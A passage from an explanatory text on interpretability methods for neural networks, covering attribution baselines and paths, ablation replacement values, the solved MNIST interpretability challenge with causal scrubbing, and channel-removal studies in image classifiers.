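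Biases can keep a hidden channel active on a black image, so its conductance measures only the effect of moving away from that level of activation. A channel whose activation stays constant along the path gets zero conductance, however much the later layers depend on it.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could subtly alter a picture of a microscope until its elephant score was zero, and contributions measured from that picture would still partly reflect the microscope. Their advice helps make a baseline neutral, but it doesn't determine which comparison a researcher should want.

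The path also affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line because it treats symmetric inputs equally. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal contributions. They also argued that only methods based on paths satisfy completeness and several other basic requirements. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this claim was false as stated. The theorem behind it concerns functions that never decrease, whereas a network's output can go up or down, and the claim needs an extra axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later gave four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. This is a good reason to use the method if we want those properties, but others may matter more for a particular question.

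A straight path through images is usually not straight in the hidden layer. In the redundancy example, suppose a rises in proportion to the image's brightness, while b stays at zero until half brightness and then rises twice as fast as a. Both still end at 1. The output now reaches its limit at two thirds of full brightness, when a is 0.67 and b is 0.33, so their conductances are also 0.67 and 0.33. Channel a gets twice the credit because it became active sooner, even though both channels affect the later layers in the same way.

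We could avoid this by moving in a straight line through the hidden activations instead, which would give 0.5 each. Melander and colleagues describe both versions but prefer the path through images because it also lets them divide each channel's contribution among the pixels. Another disadvantage of the straight path is that it can pass through combinations of activations that no image produces.

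The path through images still includes some unfamiliar inputs. A photograph at a tenth of its brightness may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the gradients there count as much as those near the original. Using a real photograph as the baseline makes the starting point more natural, but an average of two photographs is still an odd image. Removing a channel has the same problem, because the other channels' activations may never have occurred in training with that one missing.

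Gradients can also fluctuate sharply between nearby points. Melander and colleagues report that gradient times activation is prone to this noise. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points, which takes longer. With ten steps, it took Melander and colleagues 4.1 hours to process 50,000 images through 16 layers of ResNet-50, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of gradient times activation. Lundstrom and colleagues identify a common class of functions for which a small change to the image can still greatly alter its Integrated Gradients. Other remedies include averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, and choosing an integration path that avoids noisy regions.

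### Tests on hidden units

No one knows the true contributions of channels in a trained network, so most tests compare attributions with the results of ablation, which replaces activations and measures the change in output. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for filters in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For each of 100 images, they removed the ten filters that a method ranked highest, one at a time. The correlation between a filter's score and the drop in the logit when it was removed was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone.

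This is strong evidence against using activation as a measure of importance, but weaker evidence for preferring gradient times activation to conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that removing one filter at a time resembles a gradient measured over a larger step, which favours the gradient method. Removing filters one at a time also gives no credit to filters that can stand in for one another. The correlations are not strictly comparable either, because each method was tested on its own selection of filters.

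In another test, the researchers trained small classifiers using only the filters that each method ranked highest for a set of classes. With five filters, the classifiers reached 69% accuracy using conductance and 57% using gradient times activation. With twenty, they reached 88% and 84%. These results indicate which filters carry information about a class, and a filter can do that without raising the class's logit.

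In a network that classifies handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues took the 10% of neurons in a convolutional layer whose activations differed most from their values on a black image, and reset them to those values. They compared the change in the top class's logit, relative to the average logit, with the sum of those neurons' contributions. Conductance did no better than gradient times activation. Its mean error was 457.9 against 457.3 in the first convolutional layer, and 255.5 against 255.3 in the second. Completeness guarantees that the contributions sum to the change in output only when every neuron in the layer is reset to its baseline.

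The two methods may have agreed so closely because biases mattered little in this network. In a ReLU network without biases, halving the brightness of an image halves every activation and leaves every gradient unchanged. Conductance from a black baseline then equals gradient times activation. The disagreements in the examples above all arise from the biases of −3 and −1. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against assuming that the agreement holds elsewhere.

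DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backwards through the network, reduced the errors to 422.2 and 145.7. It was also about 37 times faster than conductance with ten steps. However, it can assign different contributions in two networks that compute the same function, because its rules depend on how each network computes it.

Recent comparisons do not agree on the best method either. *NeurFlow* (2025), which scores the connections between neurons in image classifiers, found that Integrated Gradients gave higher correlations than SmoothGrad and about the same as Gradient SHAP, a related method that uses random baselines. *Feature salience* (2026) tested five methods of attributing outputs to pixels, including Integrated Gradients, on images with watermarks or altered lightness, alongside two baselines that ignored the trained model. It concluded that a feature's salience drives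 the explanations, rather than how informative the feature is for the task. The study did not examine hidden channels, but the concern plausibly extends to them, since the methods here multiply a gradient by an activation or a change in activation.

The largest reported improvement comes from learning the scores. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for components of language models, such as neurons and attention heads. The method repeatedly chooses how many components to keep, gives the others values from a different input, and adjusts the scores so that keeping the highest-scoring components best preserves the original behaviour. After a single adjustment, the scores would on average match a form of Integrated Gradients. With full training, the method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark, against 1.95 for the next entrant, and it also beat the gradient methods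 that the researchers tuned themselves. The benchmark measures almost exactly what the method trains for, so this is good evidence that it finds components sufficient for a behaviour. It doesn't show that the scores better measure each component's separate effect.

### Contributions as predictions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raises a more fundamental objection. It applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's contribution depends only on its own function. The paper proves that for reasonably flexible models, such a method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to changes in a feature near the example.

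At a = 2, the one-channel network and a network that computes y = a/2 both output 1, and Integrated Gradients gives the channel a contribution of +1 in both. But increasing a slightly would lower the first network's output and raise the second's. The contribution can't be used to predict which will happen, because it depends on the whole path from the baseline. A contribution of zero also doesn't mean that the output doesn't depend on the channel, since rises and falls in the output along the path can cancel.

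The theorem concerns input features, but we can treat a hidden layer as the input to the rest of the network. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so contributions may still be informative for a particular network, and they are exact for a linear one. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend defining the question precisely and then testing the model directly, many times if necessary. For channels, this means using the gradient to predict the effect of a very small change, and removing the channel to measure the effect of removal.

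Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply to their learned scores because they optimise the scores directly for a stated task, as Bilodeau and colleagues had urged. Their method produces only a ranking, which stays the same if we add a constant to every score. The scores therefore have no meaningful zero, and a low score could mean either that a channel has no effect or that it lowers the output.

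## How the replacement value can reverse an ablation result

The result of an ablation can depend heavily on the values that replace a channel's activations. In 2023, two researchers zeroed a group of units that push images towards one of a network's two classes. The network then assigned nearly every image to that same class. When they used a different replacement value, the ablation moved images away from that class, as expected.

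### What to put in a channel's place

Zero ablation sets every activation in the channel to zero, and mean ablation replaces them with the channel's average over a dataset, so they compare the channel with the two baselines described earlier, no activity and typical activity. Minimum ablation uses the channel's lowest value in the dataset. It suits a detector that stays near that value when its pattern is absent, because it then measures the effect of detecting the pattern. Resampling ablation uses the channel's activations on another input, usually a random one, to test whether the output depends on the channel's information about the current input.

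With a linear readout, replacing an activation a with r changes a margin by w(r − a), where w is the channel's weight on that margin. Zero and mean ablation can therefore move the margin in opposite directions.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety organisation, argues for resampling. It says that "this component doesn't matter" is more useful as a claim that the component's activations carry no relevant information about the particular input, even if the network relies on their usual range. Resampling fits this claim because it keeps the usual range and breaks the link with the input. Replacing the activations with huge numbers would test the stronger claim that the network never uses them, but it would wreck the network's behaviour.

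The post's appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, gives examples of how the other methods can mislead. Suppose a model estimates a quantity, and one component is irrelevant on the inputs we are studying. Holding that component at its mean raises every estimate, perhaps because the component never takes that value in normal use. Ablation will then improve accuracy if the model usually guesses too low on these inputs, and reduce accuracy if the model usually guesses too high. An improvement after ablation may therefore come from the replacement value, even if the component was doing no harm.

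Another example is a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. The model normally uses components M1 and M2 but has learned to use M3 when M2 is off. Setting M2 to zero makes the model use M3, so performance barely falls and M2 looks irrelevant. Resampling M2 does more damage because the model still relies on M2, which now carries information about the wrong input.

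That damage is evidence that the model uses M2, but it overstates how much the model would lose without M2, because misleading information can be worse than none. Like other kinds of ablation, resampling can also create unfamiliar combinations of activations.

### A network trained on a secret rule

In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT challenged other researchers to work out how a small convolutional network he had trained operated, and so recover the rule he had used to label its training data. His rule divided MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two classes of roughly equal size. The network classified 95.58% of the test images correctly. Casper's hints included a picture of a handwritten 1.

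Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, which Heimersheim wrote as StefanHex (2023), describes a network with two convolutional layers, each with a ReLU and pooling, then a fully connected layer of 200 neurons, another ReLU and a final layer with two logits. The solvers studied the 200 neurons, not the convolutional channels. Each neuron has a single activation instead of a grid, but the final layer multiplies it by a weight as it would a pooled channel, so the formula w(r − a) applies to both.

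The solvers first subtracted class 0's final weights from class 1's, which gave each neuron's weight on the margin of class 1 over class 0. They then reduced the 200 activations to the two directions of greatest variation. Plotted this way, the images formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along the two arms. Synthetic images for the neurons showed either a 1 or its negative, with light and dark swapped. Casper's hint image was at the far end of one arm of the plot, and its negative lay along the other.

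They concluded that 48 neurons detect similarity to the 1, 31 detect similarity to its negative ("anti-1" detectors), and the other 121 do nothing useful. Every neuron with a significant effect pushes the margin towards class 1 when it fires. Heimersheim found this unusual, because a classifier normally has some neurons for each class. Here class 0 seems to be the default, which the network outputs when it detects neither pattern.

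### Why zeroing the detectors backfired

Setting the "anti-1" detectors to zero sent almost all images to class 1. If these detectors supported class 1, removing them should have sent some images to class 0. The solvers plotted each group's contribution to the margin for each image. When the negative 1 was absent, the "anti-1" detectors' contribution was below zero, which pushed images towards class 0. Zeroing the detectors removed that push.

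In this invented example, the "1" detectors contribute 0 to the margin at rest and 5 when they detect their pattern, the "anti-1" detectors contribute −3 at rest and 3 on detection, and the biases add 1. A positive margin means class 1. The table gives the margin before and after ablating the "anti-1" detectors. The mean is calculated by assuming that 14,000 of 60,000 images resemble the negative 1, roughly the proportion that the solvers found.

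| Image resembles | No ablation | Zero | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1 | 3 | 6 | 4.4 | 3 |
| Neither | −2 | 1 | −0.6 | −2 |
| The negative 1 | 4 | 1 | −0.6 | −2 |

Zeroing puts every image in class 1. Minimum ablation changes the class of only the images that resemble the negative 1, as we would expect from removing their detector. Mean ablation gives the same classes as minimum ablation here, but it brings the images with neither pattern closer to class 1, and a higher mean could have put them in that class. Resampling would put about 23% of the images with neither pattern in class 1, because it would give them activations from an image that resembles the negative 1.

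Someone who had tried only zero ablation might have concluded that the "anti-1" detectors suppress class 1. Compared with zero, they do suppress it while at rest, and the network needs this to recognise class 0. But the resting contribution is about the same for every image without the pattern, so it works much like a bias. The rise above that level distinguishes one image from another.

The solvers repeated the test, setting each neuron to its minimum over the dataset. Ablating either group now lowered the margin. On images closer to the negative 1, removing the "anti-1" detectors reduced performance to about 50%, while removing the "1" detectors barely affected it. On images closer to the 1, the effects were reversed. Performance would be about 50% if the network assigned every image in that part of the dataset to class 0, since about half of them belonged there.

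The solvers' results are hard to reconcile with the list of layers. A ReLU cannot output a negative number, so if one follows the 200 neurons, a negative contribution requires a positive activation and a negative weight. But a neuron with a negative weight would push towards class 0 when it fired, and setting it to its minimum would raise the margin. The solvers found the opposite in both cases. Measuring the neurons before the ReLU would not explain the results, because the ReLU turns a negative resting value into zero, so replacing that value with zero would change nothing.

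The findings are consistent if the final layer receives negative values, as it would if the trained network had no ReLU at that point. StefanHex does not address the discrepancy. The explanation for the failed ablation requires only a negative resting contribution, whatever its cause. But the success of minimum ablation also requires that a neuron's activation rise when it detects its pattern. If the activation falls instead, the minimum would represent the strongest detection.

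### Testing the explanation with causal scrubbing

Minimum ablation tested what each group of detectors does. To test the whole explanation, the solvers used causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's post introduced. A researcher first states a hypothesis about which parts of a network compute which quantities. The researcher then replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference, and checks whether the network still performs as before.

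Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D combines the two answers, and C is irrelevant. Since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4). C's activation can come from any input. The method starts at the output and works backward, making as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows.

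For the MNIST network, the solvers gave each supposedly useless neuron its activation from a random image. A detector that should have been inactive received its activation from another image on which it should also have been inactive. A detector that should have been active received its activation from an image that resembled the 1 or its negative to a similar degree. With all these swaps, 93% to 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. The figure dropped below 93% only when the solvers let the similarity scores of the swapped images differ by more than 1%.

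This strongly supports the explanation, because replacing the activations without regard to the image would preserve only about half the labels. The solvers accept that the remaining 6% or so of the network's behaviour does not fit their hypothesis, but they do not identify the cause. Some images may lie so close to the boundary between classes that a small change moves them across it. The detectors may also respond to details that a single similarity score leaves out, or some of the 121 other neurons may have a small effect. The network's own mistakes do not explain the gap, because the test compares its labels before and after the swaps, and a complete explanation would reproduce those mistakes too.

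Causal scrubbing also cannot rule out every wrong explanation. It tests whether a hypothesis groups inputs correctly, and Redwood Research acknowledges that this is weaker than testing the whole hypothesis. In this case, the swaps would not have revealed the negative resting contribution, because replacing one resting value with another leaves that contribution in place.

### The solvers' rule and Casper's rule

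The solvers also proposed a formula for the labels. It subtracts one half from each pixel of the hint image, multiplies the result by the matching pixel of the image being classified, and adds up the products. The image belongs to class 0 if the total is between −17,305 and −7,762, and to class 1 otherwise. The total is above this range for about 17,000 images, below it for 14,000 and within it for 29,000. The formula gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of images.

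Casper later disclosed the real rule in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. It uses the L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel differences) between an image and the hint image. Images at a small or large distance belong to class 1, and those at a medium distance belong to class 0.

The two rules sound different but are nearly equivalent. Let x_i be a pixel of the image, scaled from 0 to 1, and t_i the matching pixel of the hint image. If every t_i is exactly 0 or 1, then

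$$\sum_i |x_i - t_i| = \sum_i t_i - 2\sum_i x_i\left(t_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The first sum on the right is the same for every image, and the second is the solvers' score. The distance therefore falls as the score rises, and a middle range of scores corresponds to a middle range of distances. If the hint image contains any grey pixels, this correspondence is approximate.

Casper called the solution a clear win for research on networks' internal workings and considered the causal scrubbing test its most compelling evidence. He regretted giving the hint image because it had let someone else find the rule just by experimenting with the model. That is a good reason not to treat the match between the two rules as evidence about the neurons, and the support for the detectors comes instead from the ablations and swaps.

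### Resting values in other networks

A ReLU stops a channel from going below zero, but a bias can keep the channel above zero, and some channels in the maze agent never fall to zero. If such a channel has a negative weight on a logit, zeroing it will raise that logit even on images that lack the channel's pattern. Some networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as GELU or SiLU, whose outputs can be slightly negative. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* argues that language models use this negative region, so we cannot assume that zero means "off" in these networks either.

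Results from image classifiers also suggest that a unit's usual activity level matters. Hayne et al. (2022), in *Much Easier Said than Done*, ablated groups of units in AlexNet and three other convolutional networks. A unit's selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better than selectivity alone. We would expect this from zero ablation because it changes highly active units more than less active ones, but highly active units may also be more important.

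In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) propose peak ablation, which replaces each unit's activation with its most common value. They reason that a unit has a default level and that relevant features move it away from that level. Any constant removes the same information about the input, so if one constant does less damage than another, it probably disturbs the rest of the network less. In the MNIST network, most images do not resemble the negative 1, so the most common value of an "anti-1" detector would probably be close to its resting value. That value would also be less sensitive to a single extreme image than the minimum is.

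In their experiments on transformers, the choice of constant made little difference. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in an image classifier, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 47.7% with peak ablation and to 48.7% with either the mean or zero. The difference between these results is well within the variation between runs. Replacing the activations with ones taken from images of random pixels reduced accuracy to 39.3%, but such images are much stranger than the ordinary inputs that Redwood Research recommends. In the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with the mean and 48.0% with zero.

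Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the small differences to the fact that most of these neurons have activations spread evenly around zero. A minority do not. For example, one neuron in the language model RoBERTa has two common activation values, both nonzero. When researchers ablate thousands of random neurons together, the typical neurons largely determine the result. In a study of a single channel, an unusual resting value could determine even the sign of the effect.

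## Removing channels from image classifiers

In 2018, two groups removed channels from image classifiers one at a time and reached opposite conclusions. The first concluded that channels that respond selectively to a class matter no more than other channels, and may even be harmful. The second found that removing a single selective channel could lower a network's accuracy on one class by 50 percentage points. Both sets of measurements can be right, because the first group averaged over all classes and the second measured each class separately.

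### Average accuracy and accuracy on one class

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied a fully connected network for MNIST digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer residual network for ImageNet. For each unit, they found the class that activated it most on average and computed the selectivity index described earlier, which is 1 if the unit is active only on that class and 0 if it is equally active on all classes. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error rose across all the test images.

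A channel's selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage done by removing it. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing others.

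Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective channels might harm performance, partly because batch normalisation, which usually helps networks, made channels less selective. This is weak evidence of harm, because batch normalisation also changes much else. A negative correlation between selectivity and importance shows only that selective channels matter less than others, not that removing them improves the network.

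Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-18 but measured accuracy on each class separately. They trained one AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene, and channel 115 in its last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 points on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing any one channel in this layer lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point, but for more than half of the channels, it lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

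When every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops on each class, so a 23-point drop on one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective channels lowers overall accuracy less. But removing those channels lowered accuracy more on the worst-affected class. Removing a less selective channel can lower overall accuracy more because it can do a little damage to many classes, whereas a channel that responds to one kind of scene affects only a few.

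The worst loss among 365 classes will look large partly by chance. To check for this, the researchers removed random directions, each a mixture of all the channels in a layer, and found that the worst losses were smaller. Single channels therefore specialise more than random mixtures.

A channel's apparent role was a useful but unreliable guide to the effect of removing it. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which class would lose the most accuracy, using each channel's selectivity for every class. On networks not used in training, it was right for 38% of the channels, far better than guessing among 365 classes. Removing a channel also slightly improved accuracy on a few classes, which had no evident connection to what the channel detected. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units mattered for most classes, some for particular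 classes and some for none.

### Which groups of channels are enough

Bau and colleagues removed groups of channels from the 512 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network for the 365 scene classes. They measured how accurately the network could then tell one kind of scene from all the others, where guessing would give 50%. To choose the groups, they ranked channels by how much removing each one alone reduced this accuracy on training images. They then tested the groups on other images.

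For ski resorts, the four most important channels detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. Ski resorts alone can't explain this drop, because misclassifying every image of one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. The channels must also help with other scenes, as we would expect of detectors for snow and trees.

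The researchers then did the reverse, keeping the top 20 channels and removing the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. The other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. The other 492 channels therefore cannot replace the top 20, which are almost enough on their own. However, keeping only the ski resort channels reduced accuracy over all classes to 2.1%. Ski resorts may have been easier to identify because the network had lost evidence for other scenes.

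The activations of the most important channels for a class mostly correlated positively with that class. These channels' effects usually match their apparent roles, so channels that act against their apparent role are more likely to be among the less important ones.

Ranking channels by their separate effects can miss combinations that matter. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) search directly for a group of channels that is enough to preserve the logit for a class. They multiply each channel in a layer by its own number between 0 and 1, and optimize these numbers to make the logit as high as possible while keeping a fixed number of them close to 1 and the rest close to 0. They repeat this for groups of different sizes and take the smallest group that keeps the logit at least as high as the original. In a GoogLeNet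 layer with 528 channels, 25 were enough for one example image.

The other 503 channels may still have contributed to the logit. Suppose three channels contribute 5, 3 and −3. The search can keep only the first and still get the full total of 5, because the evidence for the class that it removes cancels the evidence against it. The search also maximises a single logit rather than its margin over other classes, so the channels it keeps could raise a rival class's logit by even more.

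### Shapley values for channels

Removing a channel can have a different effect depending on which other channels are present. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, average over all the possibilities. Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the channels in group S work normally and all the others stay at their mean activation. For a network with n channels, the Shapley value of channel i is

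$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

where the sum covers every group that does not contain channel i. The binomial coefficient is the number of such groups of a given size, so each size counts equally. This matches the earlier description of the Shapley value as an average over every order in which the channels could return.

The Shapley values satisfy completeness, so they sum to the difference between the full network's performance and its performance with every channel ablated. A channel that never makes a difference gets zero, and two interchangeable channels get equal values. If we add two measures of performance, each channel's Shapley value for the combined measure is the sum of its values for the two. No other way of dividing the total has all four properties.

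The table gives three invented examples with two channels, A and B. The first four rows show the network's accuracy as a percentage.

| | Each needs the other | Either is enough | A has a negative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither channel | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| B only | 50 | 80 | 70 |
| Both channels | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Shapley value of A | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Loss from removing A alone | 30 | 0 | 10 |

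The first example follows a case from Ghorbani and Zou in which two neurons, A and B, help only as a pair. Restoring A before B lowers accuracy by 10 points, and restoring it after B raises accuracy by 30, so A's average contribution is 10 points. In the second example, removing only A has no effect because B can do the same work, but A still gets half the credit.

A negative Shapley value means that a channel lowers performance on average over all the groups it could join. In the third example, which is the most relevant to harmful channels, A lowers accuracy by 20 points on its own but raises it by 10 when B is present. Its Shapley value is −5, yet removing it from the complete network would reduce accuracy. A negative value is therefore a reason to test a channel's removal, but it doesn't predict the result.

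A network with thousands of channels has far too many groups of channels to test them all. Ghorbani and Zou instead remove channels in randomly sampled orders, stopping each time performance collapses. They also concentrate on channels when it is unclear whether they belong in the top 100.

They applied this to Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 17,216 filters before its final layer. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top twenty lowered it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The drops from removing the top filters are much larger than those from single removals in AlexNet, but here the researchers chose filters from the whole network and removed them together. Many of the top 100 filters were in early layers, whose outputs affect all later layers. When the researchers chose filters by conductance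 instead, they had to remove about twice as many to lower accuracy by a similar amount.

One study of harmful filters used a network with 2,976 filters that classifies faces as male or female. It calculated each filter's Shapley value for accuracy on a set of photographs with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. On photographs like those in the training data, removing them lowered accuracy slightly, so as a group they had been slightly useful there.

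### Predicting the effect of many ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, try to predict what will happen when we remove any given group of filters. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), analyses one image at a time. For a ResNet-50 with 22,720 filters, a program chooses 5% of the filters at random, sets their weights to zero and records the margin of the correct class over its strongest rival. After 100,000 of these ablations, linear regression finds a constant b and a score w_i for each filter that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

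$$\text{margin} \approx b + \sum_{i\ \text{not ablated}} w_i.$$

A negative score means that the filter tends to lower the margin, so removing it should help the network classify this image correctly. The score measures the filter's average effect when about 5% of the network is missing, so it stays closer to the complete network's behaviour than a Shapley value, which gives equal weight to groups of every size.

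Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random groups of the same size. The average correlation between the predicted and actual margins was 0.65, so the linear model accounts for only about 42% of the variation. Removing each filter separately and adding up the effects gave a correlation of only 0.34, so filters interact substantially even when 95% of the network is intact. For a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10, the scores gave a correlation of 0.74 when 10% of the filters were missing and 0.68 when 15% were. Conductance predicted the results poorly, but it was not designed for this task.

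The researchers then used the scores to improve networks without retraining. They looked for filters that scored much lower on the images where they wanted to improve accuracy than on other images. One ResNet-50 classified birds as water birds or land birds, and its training photographs mostly showed water birds against water and land birds against land. Its accuracy was 64% on the worst combination of bird and background. Removing 210 filters raised this to 83% without reducing average accuracy. Another network identified blond hair but did badly on blond men, who were rare in its training data. Removing 26 filters raised accuracy on its worst group from 47% to 85%, while accuracy on the whole test set fell by 5%.

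The removed filters may have detected backgrounds or signs of gender. These cues usually help the network classify images, but they mislead it when they appear with a different class than usual. If so, the filters resemble the maze channel that pushes the mouse up, whose effect is harmful but not reversed. The accuracy improvements fit this explanation but don't confirm what the filters detect.

Shah and colleagues could also correct single mistakes by removing filters. Removing three filters changed the network's answer for one photograph from "keyboard" to the correct answer, "ballpoint pen". They could do this separately for every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, with a median loss of overall accuracy of no more than 0.2%. If removing a few well-chosen filters can correct almost any mistake, then a correction is weak evidence that those filters are generally harmful.

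### When other channels recover a prediction

After we alter an image, the network can also reach the same prediction through different channels. This affects the insertion test, a common way to evaluate maps of important pixels. The test starts with a blank image and restores pixels from most to least important according to the map. The score is the average probability of the predicted class over these steps. A high score shows that the pixels ranked highest are enough to recover the prediction, but not that the network recovers it through the same channels.

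In *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (since revised), Zhang and McMillan (2025) test this by removing channels from the last convolutional block of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, or ResNet-50, which has 2,048. With the original photograph as input, a program sets each channel to zero in turn and removes the one whose absence lowers the predicted class's probability most. It keeps that channel at zero and removes another the same way, repeating until the probability is at most half its original value. The removed channels form a set S that supported the original prediction.

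The researchers then repeat the insertion test with S set to zero throughout. If A is the original insertion score and A₋S is the new one, they compute

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}.$$

A low ratio means that the recovered prediction depends on the original supporting channels, and a high ratio means that other channels can produce the prediction without them. The paper calls the second case pathway rerouting.

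The researchers compared existing methods, including Grad-CAM, with their own method, which adjusts a map to maximise the logit of the predicted class at several stages of the insertion test. The unconstrained form of their method does not keep the activations close to those from the original photograph. It had higher insertion scores than Grad-CAM, 0.729 against 0.453 on VGG-16 and 0.849 against 0.563 on ResNet-50. The table gives the ratio ρ, measured on 3,000 images. The researchers tested random removals only on VGG-16, using the same number of channels as S.

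| Map and channels removed | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, supporting channels | 0.388 | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained method, supporting channels | 0.793 | 0.822 |
| Grad-CAM, random channels | 0.994 | – |
| Unconstrained method, random channels | 1.001 | – |

Removing the supporting channels reduced Grad-CAM's score by more than half but the unconstrained method's score by only about a fifth. On VGG-16, the unconstrained method would still score about 0.58, which is higher than Grad-CAM's score with every channel intact. The difference between the methods persisted when the researchers chose supporting channels in two earlier layers of VGG-16 or stopped the selection at an earlier or later point.

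"Rerouting" here means that the altered images activate other channels. The network's weights stay the same, so it is not compensating for the missing channels. The unconstrained method can also create evidence that was absent from the original image. Starting from a completely black image, with a particular class as the target, it made VGG-16 predict that class in 94.7% of attempts. A version of the method that discourages changes to the activations succeeded in only 0.1%. That version's ratio on the photographs was 0.360, slightly below Grad-CAM's.

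A high ratio shows that other channels are sufficient, but the supporting channels may still be contributing. Suppose they add 4 to the margin between two classes. If the total margin is 8, removing them leaves 4, and the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.98. If the total margin is 2, removing them leaves −2, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The unconstrained method maximizes the logit, so part of its high ratio could come from a larger margin. Other evidence suggests a real change in how the network reaches its answer. On VGG-16, the method's images moved the activations much further from their original values than images from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference of 3.619 compared with 0.573.

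Given this result, a network that makes the same prediction after an intervention is not necessarily using the same channels as before.

### Spare copies and unfamiliar activations

Most of these tests can miss redundant channels. If two channels perform the same function, a ranking based on single removals will place both near the bottom. Zhang and McMillan's selection can also miss them, because it tries one additional channel at a time, and removing either one won't lower the probability until the other has been removed. Testing pairs would reveal this kind of redundancy, but a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and three or more channels could perform the same function.

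How a network is trained affects how much redundancy to expect. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout and found that they lost little accuracy on their training images until the fraction of units removed exceeded the dropout fraction. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on correct labels. They suggest that a memorising network has just enough redundant copies of what it learned to stay accurate under dropout. Zhou and colleagues found that applying dropout to AlexNet's last convolutional layer greatly reduced how much removing any one channel damaged a class. Information about each class was spread over more channels, so the small effect of removing one channel did not mean that the layer was unimportant.

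Removing channels that a process depends on may also leave other ways to get the same result. Ghorbani and Zou identified 16 filters in Inception-v3 that helped an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to images. Removing them reduced the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, and accuracy on ordinary images from 74% to 67%. But the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew which filters were missing could design a new attack on the altered network.

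Removing a channel can also make it seem more important than it is, because the removal disrupts later layers by giving them unfamiliar combinations of activations. Zhang and McMillan's random removals show that the number of missing channels alone does not explain their results. But these removals control less fully for disruption, because randomly chosen channels are probably less active than the supporting ones, so setting them to zero would change the activations less. Random channels with similar activity would make a stronger comparison.

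The studies also use different replacement values, so their results are harder to compare. Ghorbani and Zou used the mean to preserve the average signal that later layers receive. But Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did significantly more damage than zero ablation when they removed many channels from their CIFAR-10 networks. Zhang and McMillan avoided the mean because it could add signals resembling real features and produce ratios above 1.

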